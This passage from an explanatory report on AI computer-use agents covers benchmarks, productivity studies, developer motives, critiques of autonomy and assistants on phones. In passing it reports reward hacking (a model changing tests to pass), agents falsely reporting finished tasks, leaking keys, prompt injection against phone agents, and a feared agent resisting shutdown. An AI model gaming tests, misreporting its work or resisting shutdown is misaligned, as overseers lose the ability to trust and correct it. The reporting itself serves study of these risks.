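Agents now combine these methods. In one study of long computer tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, calling services directly or editing files. Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between this kind of work and working through the screen. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) tested an interface that offers an agent both routes, along with a structured description of the screen's contents. GPT-6 Astra needed 78 tool calls per task with this interface, compared with 112 with another, but completed only one more task out of 108.

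### Practice on whole tasks

WebGPT's developers had taught it mainly by imitation, which has a weakness on longer tasks. People who demonstrate a task usually do it correctly, so their demonstrations include few examples of what to do after a mistake. Once the model makes one, it is in a situation its training did not cover. The NorthCUA team gives this as a reason to let models learn from their own attempts.

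Their training begins with imitation of more than four million recorded steps in dozens of applications. It continues with complete workflows that a program has checked, and ends with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model attempts the same task several times, such as exporting a PDF from a spreadsheet with the overdue invoices highlighted, and a program inspects the resulting files or settings. If three of eight attempts succeed, training makes the choices in those three more likely and the choices in the other five less likely. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so the team starts with tasks on which the model has had mixed results.

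Reinforcement learning had added little to WebGPT, whose reward was a prediction of which answer people would prefer. A program that checks the finished PDF gives a clearer signal, and also rewards a model for recovering from its mistakes. But it can reward only what it checks. OSWorld 2.0, a newer test for agents, gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the program checks only the places along the route, an agent that returns a driving route gets full credit. In training, the same check would teach the model to ignore the word "walking".

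### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

Tests such as OSWorld report the share of tasks an agent completes, which depends on how hard the tasks are. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure meant to be easier to interpret in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

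Kwa and colleagues at METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attribute the increase mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and the ability to adapt to mistakes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, GPT-5 at 214 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

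Half the time is a low standard for most work. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 20. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple explanation for such gaps, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. This is the compounding calculation again, with minutes instead of steps. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

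2^(−*t*/*T*)

and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 × *T*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that gives 18 minutes, close to the 20 that METR measured. The same formula puts its 99% horizon at about 48 seconds. That is an extrapolation far beyond the data, but it shows how little work one could have handed to this model without checking it.

Equal increases on this scale may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls within this easier range. The rise since then is outside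 it and so is, if anything, more impressive.

### Longer work on a computer

By 2026, agents had passed the human score on short computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* for August listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, replaced these tasks with 108 much longer ones. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's instructions, collects receipts from an email account and charges from a bank, and finds the employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email can arrive that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another model.

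The test produces two scores, which are easy to confuse. The first is the share of tasks that an agent fully completes, and the second, the partial score, is the average share of checks that it passes. Epoch AI explains that an agent fully completes a task only if it passes every check, and that each task has about 27. An agent that passed 97% of checks would fully complete only 44% of tasks with 27 checks each, if its misses were independent.

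At launch the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 49.5% but fully completed only 13.0%. The models forgot conditions that the user had stated, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check the result. They rarely had trouble clicking or writing code. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. No model in the comparison fully completed a task of more than 163 minutes.

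One of those models was Claude Opus 4.7. METR had put the horizon of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, so a long horizon on software tasks does not carry over to office work with forms, emails and changing instructions. Success on the older OSWorld doesn't carry over to OSWorld 2.0 either. According to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), a small model, UI-Venus-2-27B, scored 80.5% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly above GPT-5.5. On OSWorld 2.0, with a limit of 150 steps, it fully completed 2.8% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%.

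Scores have risen quickly since the launch in June. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reported results for Alibaba's agents in August. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test, includes several newer models in its results table, *OSWorld 2.0*.

| Model | Source | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | *OSWorld 2.0* | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | *Qwen-CUA* | 21.2% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
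| GPT-6 Astra | *Hybrid Computer Use* | 32.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | *Hybrid Computer Use* | 35.2% | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |

Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings and does not explain the 13-point difference, which is larger than most gaps between models. Steel.dev, a site that collects such results, warns that the two versions of the test differ in their tasks and grading. It also notes that Anthropic changed both the tasks and the grading for its own run of Claude Fable 5.1, which fully completed 41.7%. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6%, but this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not comparable to the 20.6% from June. The safest conclusion is that the best agents went from completing a fifth of these tasks to at least three in ten within a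 few months.

Computer-using agents are not always faster than a person. In the *Hybrid Computer Use* tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged 114 minutes and almost $23 per task, including tasks it did not finish. OpenAI's simulation put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes.

OSWorld 2.0 also checks some tasks for harmful side effects and scores these separately from completion. In one case, an agent asked to upload a software project to a shared site could complete the upload but also publish a secret access key. In another, an agent noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of storage left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

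## Why developers made agents their main direction, and the case against it

Developers have made agents central to their plans since late 2024, although agents still failed to complete most long office tasks in the summer of 2026. Developers have explained some of their reasons publicly, and others appear in an internal OpenAI document. One company's spending records show roughly how much money agents bring in.

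The document became public through a court case in which the US government sued Google for monopolising internet search. In April 2025 the court heard evidence on what to do about the monopoly. The exhibit list in the US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025) includes a paper titled "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy", dated 2 December 2024. Large parts are blacked out, so the lack of a reason in the readable parts is weak evidence that the paper gives none.

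### Finishing the work

BGR's *Leaked Document Reveals ChatGPT's Plans To Build A 'Super-Assistant'* reports that OpenAI planned to turn ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" that would help with anything "a smart, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent person with a computer could do". The examples include finding a home, joining a gym and sending emails. Two months earlier, Anthropic had publicly made a similar case for computer use, pointing out how much modern work happens on computers. Both companies were offering to do what a chatbot leaves to its user, which Gwern had expected customers to want.

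The best evidence on whether agents finish work comes from programming, because programmers adopted them early and keep a record of every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone until a task is done. Together they raised commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, by 180%. Developers worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program.

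Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article, that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish a release. The 30% increase in releases therefore covers only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. The increase in commits for those same tools is 140%, still much larger.

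Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the material that arrives from the stage before, *X*, with human effort, *H*. How well one can replace the other depends on a number called the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25. That is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is a simplification, the output of a stage is

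*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Suppose *X* and *H* both start at 1. If AI doubles *X* and people do no more than before, output rises by 21%. If AI multiplies *X* by ten, output rises by 26%, and no further increase in *X* can raise it above that level. This is the same kind of ceiling as in Amdahl's law, applied to the amount of work instead of the time it takes.

Even released software may not be useful to anyone. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose overall from mid-2025, but use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot show which.

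*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before it is merged. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

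AI may have caused only part of this increase. To isolate its effect, He's team compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then removed the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. For example, if a developer's output rises by 50% after adopting AI while these colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2). The main estimate is that AI use at the level the company had reached by April 2026 raises output to 1.46 times its original level.

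Other methods give lower figures. Two that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the average effect since adoption at about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also say the company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on anyone's use of the tools, and that its gains are better read as an upper bound than as typical.

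The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. Agents therefore do seem to finish more of the programming, but neither study could show whether the added code was worth having.

### One skill for every program

Developers used to build special tools for their models. Anthropic wrote that with computer use, "we can make the model fit the tools", meaning the ordinary software that people already have. This one skill could replace thousands of separate connections and would also work with programs whose makers had never provided one.

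This argument has some support, since Claude's training on a few simple programs did carry over to others. But a month after that announcement, Anthropic published MCP, a standard for building the connections that computer use was meant to make unnecessary. Agents now use both methods, and computer use is probably most valuable where no connection exists, as with an old accounting program or a government form.

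Broad ability is also more useful in some settings than others. He and colleagues studied a company where adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections begun since 2022. The estimate for older collections was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also use more modern languages, so age may not explain the difference.

### Control of the way into other services

A chatbot that recommends a flight sends its user to an airline's website, but an assistant that books the flight can choose the airline, which may never deal with the customer directly. This gives the assistant's owner a say in which shops, banks and airlines get business. This reason for building agents is much more visible in OpenAI's internal document than in the launch announcements.

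The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT needs "a search index and the ability to take actions on the web". OpenAI listed Claude and Gemini as its immediate rivals, and search engines, browsers and even conversations with real people as longer-term ones. It also worried that "powerful incumbents" would use their devices and software to favour their own assistants. 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* reports that OpenAI wanted people to be able to make ChatGPT the default assistant on iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers.

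Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed some of this in court. Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI* (2025) reports that he called the super-assistant aspirational for now and said that access to Google's search data would speed up OpenAI's work. Vasant (2025), in *OpenAI would buy divested Chrome browser, executive says in US DOJ-Google trial*, reports that Turley also said OpenAI would be interested in buying Google's Chrome browser if the court forced a sale. Google had also been thinking about Chrome and agents. The US Department of Justice lists a June 2024 email with the subject "Quick perspective on Chrome+Agents" from Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

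These documents are good evidence of motive, but they do not show that the plan works. OpenAI had no phone or operating system when it wrote, and it worried that Apple, Google and Microsoft already controlled access to users. The benefit would also go mainly to the assistant's owner. A family gains from an agent that finds the cheapest electricity supplier, but loses if the agent's owner steers the family to a supplier that pays commission.

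The plan was also ahead of the technology. OpenAI wrote that its newest models were "finally smart enough to reliably perform agentic tasks". Two months earlier, Claude had led the OSWorld benchmark with a score of only 14.9%. OpenAI had models the public had not yet seen, but Operator, which it launched the next month, still left users to enter passwords and confirm orders.

### Charging for work

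In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as evidence that developers build agents because it makes business sense. The site accompanies a book that warns against building superhuman AI, but Altman would probably agree with it on this point. A company may pay far more for finished work than for answers, and developers need the money because training and running models takes enormous amounts of computing.

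OpenAI's internal plan was less direct, putting usage first in early 2025 and leaving new ways of earning money to the second half of the year, The Decoder reports. At least for that period, OpenAI was hoping for income from agents more than budgeting for it.

Records from the company in He and colleagues' study show how the income can grow. AI developers commonly charge business customers by the token, a small piece of text that the model reads or writes, and an agent reads and writes a lot of text as it repeats its loop. The company's average spending on Claude Code for each of its developers rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. ChatGPT's first paid subscription, by comparison, cost $20 a month.

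The same records are less favorable for the customer. Over those months, each developer's pull requests grew about 1.7-fold while spending grew about 20-fold, so the token cost of each pull request rose more than tenfold. The figures also do not show whether Anthropic made a profit, since it had to pay for the computing behind every token.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, suggests that many customers are still paying for AI in the hope of future profits. The survey questioned 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Only 37% of all respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit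 to AI, about the same as the year before.

The 37% figure is not proof that agents fail to pay, because it covers organisations of every size and every use of AI, including chatbots, and profits may take longer than a year to appear. Many respondents who saw no effect on their organisation's overall profit still reported savings or extra revenue in particular departments. But all of these answers are people's own estimates. Eight in ten said AI had made them more productive, which people can misjudge. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing they had worked faster.

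About a fifth of respondents said that operating costs had already limited their use of AI, though most organisations planned to invest more. As long as they invest, agents can bring developers revenue whether or not customers profit from them.

### Learning from what happens

Some developers want agents because models can learn from acting. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argue that AI is running short of high-quality human data, and that systems will have to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Text that records what somebody did can't show a model what would have happened if it had clicked a different button.

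Computer-use agents such as NorthCUA learn partly from their own attempts, which gives this argument some support. But an agent can practise in copies of ordinary programs, with no customers or real accounts. The need for feedback is therefore a reason to train agents, and a much weaker reason to sell them or give them control of anything that matters. Real use reveals situations that no practice environment contains, though a company could collect many of these while a person still approves each action.

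The feedback can also train a model to cheat. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which If Anyone Builds It quotes, the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or changing the tests. A reward for passing tests reinforces this behavior unless somebody notices it, while training on text prediction alone does not.

### Automating AI research

AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers, so developers can use a good agent to build their next model. In July 2025, two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used their latest agent to help train a better version of itself.

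Both leading companies have since published figures. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

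These figures are the companies' measurements of their own products. Anthropic even used its models to rate how much of the work its models had led. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. The code figure is the easiest to misread because, as the programming studies show, little of an increase in code may reach the end of the process.

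*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) is one of the few independent checks. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle anything, but they are consistent with the view that agents speed up the parts of research that somebody has already defined, while people still decide what to ask and whether to believe the answer.

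Help with research is the reason for building agents most likely to reinforce itself, because a developer can use its agents to improve them sooner. It is also the reason that most worries critics.

### Releasing agents while they are weak

Anthropic also gave a safety reason. In October 2024, it found that the version of Claude that could use a computer needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, which were already in place. Levels 3 and 4 were for models that might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged it "likely better" to introduce computer use at Level 2 than to wait and add it to a much more dangerous model, because the company could then start working on any problems "before the stakes are too high".

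Anthropic's wording is more modest than some later versions of the argument, because it did not claim that early problems would be minor or that it would solve them. It described computer use mainly as a way for models to apply abilities they already had, so it worried more about present harms than future ones. With US elections a few weeks away, for example, it set up systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media and registering web domains.

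Early release lets people find faults in a model while it is too weak to do much with them. But only seven months after the launch, in May 2025, Anthropic introduced Level 3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, ending the period in which all its models needed only Level 2. A problem found early can also remain unsolved while models become more capable and customers come to depend on them. Prompt injection, which researchers demonstrated in 2023, still has no complete remedy. When agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, developers had to pause training on models far stronger than the Claude of 2024.

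Early release makes agents safer only if the developer is willing to hold back the next model until it has addressed the problems it found in the last one. The announcement did not promise this for computer use, but it said safety teams would work alongside the researchers as the skill improved.

### The objection to full autonomy

In February 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic were offering their first computer-using agents, four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argued that developers should stop short of full autonomy. Their paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), ranks systems by how much control people give up. The table applies its levels to the heating example.

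| Level | What the model decides | In the house |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It writes a heating tip for the family to read |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sends a question about prices to the tariff page |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | It sets the thermostat to 17 °C |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | It reads prices and the calendar, then sets the heating |
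| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to create and run | It writes its own program to control the boiler |

Mitchell's team collected statements about agents from research, news and product marketing, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and accuracy, and considered how greater autonomy affects each. They judge that it brings both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, but increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. At the lower four levels of autonomy, developers decide what code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from sending data to strangers. An agent that writes new code may find a route they didn't think to block.

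They also worry about harmless steps that cause harm in combination, and about agents that use a screen as a person does. A website may be unable to tell that the visitor deleting files or paying with a stored credit card is an agent. As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

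The conclusion that risk grows with the control people hand over is hard to dispute. Using the ability to create and run code as the threshold for full autonomy is more doubtful. The paper's text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table of levels omits that condition. By the table's definition, a programming agent that writes and tests code on an isolated computer is fully autonomous, though it may be unable to hurt anyone. However, an agent with one ready-made tool and permission to switch off the heating in 10,000 homes is placed a level lower.

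The condition makes the proposal more sensible but less radical, since few developers openly propose building agents without constraints. The question is then whether the constraints work, and the review of statements cannot settle that.

Mitchell and colleagues also find "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. That claim was easier to defend in early 2025. Many programmers have since adopted agents that write and run code, and the productivity studies found real but limited gains. A defender of the paper could answer that these agents work within limits and leave people to approve the result, which is the partial autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues prefer.

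### An AI that explains but does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a larger change of direction. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a pioneer of modern AI. His team mainly fears an agent more capable than people that tries to keep running, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Neither of the usual training methods rules this out. An agent trained to imitate people may copy their deception and their wish to survive, and an agent trained on rewards may look for ways to control the reward.

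Their alternative, called Scientist AI, would try to understand the world without pursuing any goal in it. One part, the world model, would generate theories that explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, would answer questions by weighing those theories. In symbols, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | theory, question) × P(theory | data)

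where the sum runs over the theories. Suppose a family asks whether its boiler will fail this winter. The system gives a 70% probability to a worn valve, which would lead to failure half the time, and 30% to a faulty sensor, which would lead to failure one time in ten. Its answer is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 38%. A system that keeps several theories in play in this way is less likely to be confident and wrong than one that commits itself to a single explanation.

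Bengio and colleagues address the old problem of an oracle whose forecast causes the outcome it predicts. They suggest that their proposed system, Scientist AI, could answer as if it did not exist or as if nobody would hear the answer. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single correct solution and more computation would bring it closer to that solution.

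Scientist AI has three proposed uses. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, help people build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail for an agent. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

A guardrail like this might have helped the grandmother in the cold front room, because it could have estimated the chance that someone was home even though the calendar did not mention anyone. Deciding how much risk to allow would still be hard. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, every action may look acceptable, but the agent will do harm once a day on average.

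The proposal's greatest weakness is that it was a research plan with no working system to test. Its safety guarantee applies only as computing power grows without limit, and real systems have to approximate. Bengio's team also concede that a malicious owner could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results. This is Tallinn's "master" program from 2011. The team rely on further guardrails, security and law to prevent it.

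Scientist AI would preserve more of the benefits of agents for some uses than for others. It might do much for medicine, where a good explanation or a well-designed experiment is valuable in itself. But it would not file an expense claim or book a flight. It could only supervise an agent doing those jobs, so the plan offers a way to make some agents safer as well as a reason not to build others.

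### Competition and demand

A common reply to both papers is that a developer who stops will lose to one who does not. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies and governments face this pressure. They cite Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has yet invested. They believe that only international coordination can remove the pressure, and that governments would agree to it more readily if a safer system could provide many of the same benefits.

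Competition explains why developers build agents, but it's a poor justification for building them. Every developer can use the same argument, and each new product gives the others more reason to hurry. OpenAI's fear of "powerful incumbents" is an example. A company that holds back alone could give up its market without making the world any safer, but this objection is weaker against a rule that binds every developer.

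Developers can also point out that people want agents, and Stein's download figures support this, showing a growing share of tools that take actions. But some of the demand comes from employers. Stein and colleagues mention that the online-shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. A customer's willingness to use an agent also does not show whether it harms other people, such as those whose messages are in the mailbox it reads.

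### Whether people keep checking

Partial autonomy is an appealing compromise in which the agent does the work and a person approves whatever matters. Its weakness, as Gwern described, is that people check less over time.

He and colleagues observed this as AI took over most of the programming at the company. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. Automated review spread from 19% to 84%, so in many cases one AI system was checking another's work.

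The company detected no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean much of the earlier reviewing was unnecessary. However, these measures miss undiscovered security flaws and code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

Evidence from public projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Somebody may have read those pull requests without recording a review. Agents wrote 72% of the comments.

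*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives more reason for hope. It found that people still review agents' pull requests less often than other people's, but the gap has been narrowing since about May 2025. Among projects that accept some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Maintainers may therefore be saving their attention for changes that could do more damage. That is a reasonable way to give agents partial autonomy if maintainers can tell in advance which changes those are.

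### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption of sudden change behind much of the argument for Scientist AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. A new method can appear in months, but turning it into products takes longer, and organisations need years or decades to change how they work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They also argue that a capable model is not automatically powerful, because people decide what it controls.

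On this view, society has time to adapt, and familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limited access can keep most agents under control. Companies will want to use these methods, since an agent they can't control is bad for business. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare institutions to withstand many kinds of failure than restrict AI to prevent one feared catastrophe.

The studies of agents' benefits fit the first half of this argument well. The amount of code multiplied, but releases rose modestly. More large companies scaled up agents, but the share reporting profits from AI did not change. The company with a target needed ten months to double its pull requests, even with unlimited access to the tools. If superhuman agents were about to transform the economy, one might expect larger gains in these figures.

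The confidence in business incentives is harder to accept. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year, and human review declined because nobody could keep up. The company did not obviously suffer. A firm that sees no harm from checking less will probably check even less, and it may discover the danger only through a failure that also harms people outside the firm. Slow adoption across the economy gives little protection where adoption has been fast. So far it has been fastest in software, including the software that AI developers use to build their next models.

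## 2025: assistants gain control of phones and home appliances

Programmers adopted agents earlier than most people, but in 2025 Amazon and Google began to build them for households. On 26 February, Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant that runs on large language models (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That spring, Google demonstrated Gemini scrolling and tapping through apps on a phone, though customers could not use this until March 2026. In August, Google announced Gemini for Home, which puts Gemini models into smart speakers and displays.

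### Two ways to control a phone

An assistant can operate phone apps in the same two ways an agent operates a computer. It can call functions an app's programmers wrote, or it can use the screen. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, announced both methods for Google's Android phones in February 2026.

Android apps can offer functions to assistants. Google calls these AppFunctions, and its *Overview of AppFunctions* compares them to the tools that MCP servers offer. The programmer of a shopping-list app can mark a function such as "add items" as open to assistants and describe it in ordinary language. Android adds the description to an index on the phone. An assistant with the right permission searches the index, chooses a function and fills in its inputs. In one of Google's examples, a user wants to add the ingredients of a noodle recipe from Lisa's email to a shopping list. The assistant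 calls the email app's search function, picks out the ingredients and calls the shopping-list app's function to add them.

This method lets the programmer decide what an assistant can do. A banking app could offer a function that reads the balance and none that moves money, but somebody has to write every function. In May 2026, Gemini could already use functions to find pictures in Samsung's photo gallery and to manage calendars and notes, but Google was still testing the wider system privately with selected developers. Functions do not prevent prompt injection either, because the text of Lisa's email still reaches the model.

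The other method, Computer Control, needs no work from the app's programmers. Google's *Android Computer Control* describes an assistant, installed by the phone's manufacturer, that opens an app on a virtual display in the background. The assistant uses screenshots and simulated taps to operate the app, much as an agent does on a computer. Android asks the user for permission before the assistant first controls an app. The assistant can use up to six apps in a session, one after another, and the phone allows only one session at a time.

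Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says that programmers keep control when an assistant uses their app through functions, whereas Computer Control gives that control to the assistant. Within an app, the assistant can take many more actions through the screen, since it can tap anything a person could. It also reads whatever the screen shows, which in a food-delivery app includes text written by restaurants and reviewers.

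Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that instructions hidden in an app could lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation or change a delivery address. Even without an attacker, Gemini may tap the wrong button, buy something without permission or report that it has finished a task when it hasn't. Jonah and colleagues found such false reports in their scheduling tests.

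Google therefore limits what Gemini can do through the screen. Google's rules for Android phone manufacturers allow only assistants on an approved list to use Computer Control. Gemini can open only certain apps, and it works in a virtual window that Google describes as cut off from the rest of the phone. It hands control to the user for passwords, payment details and the final step of a purchase. If an app offers Gemini a direct connection, Gemini uses that instead of the screen.

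Even so, the help page calls monitoring the most important protection and says users are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reported similar warnings in a test version of the app and called the advice to monitor it counterproductive for a feature meant to need little supervision. The complaint is fair, because someone who watches Gemini order a pizza saves a few taps but hardly any time.

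The test version also contained a privacy notice saying that trained reviewers look at screenshots of Gemini's work if the user has not turned off a setting called Keep Activity. 9to5Google reported in March that Google processes these tasks on its own servers, so the screen content Gemini processes does not stay on the phone.

### Phone control in late 2026

In March 2026, Gemini could operate six apps through the screen, all for rides or food. Google said in July that it supported more than 40. In November, *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) revealed a list of 114 apps that Google sends to Android phones, and another 20 on a test version of Android. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so a counterfeit version does not qualify. Some listed apps did not work yet, including Microsoft Word and Outlook.

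Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a dish from a nearby restaurant through Zomato, an Indian delivery app. Gemini navigated out of an unrelated settings screen, searched for the restaurant, chose the dish and portion size, and put it in the cart along with a free dessert. It left the payment to him. Gemini could not order from Zomato's rival Swiggy, which was not on Google's list. The list thus gives Google some of the influence over other companies' customers that OpenAI had hoped to gain with its super-assistant.

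That month Google extended the feature to Britain, India and Japan. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried it for groceries, meals and rides, and found it futuristic but not perfect. The benefit may be small for errands like these. Engadget's *Gemini Intelligence brings app automation to Android* noted that most apps are already so simple that calling an Uber takes little thought. Screen control might be more useful for long or unfamiliar tasks, or for people who find a phone hard to use, but neither reviewer tested these cases.

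### From a sentence to a thermostat

Older voice assistants, such as Google Assistant and the original Alexa, could also control a thermostat. They turned speech into text and matched it to a request on a fixed list. "Set the hallway to 18 degrees", for example, matched a request to set a temperature, and the assistant filled in the room and the number. They could handle some variation in wording, but Android Central's *Google finally fixed Gemini for Home* reports that they had trouble when a user forgot the exact name of a device.

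A language model can often work out the command from a sentence that names no device or setting. In an example from TechRadar's *Google Gemini is your new smart home butler*, a user says "It's too bright in here" and Gemini dims the lights. Google presents this ability as the end of "rigid commands". In an example from its *Gemini for Home*, somebody upstairs says they are about to cook and asks for the lights by the stove, and Gemini turns on the kitchen lights downstairs.

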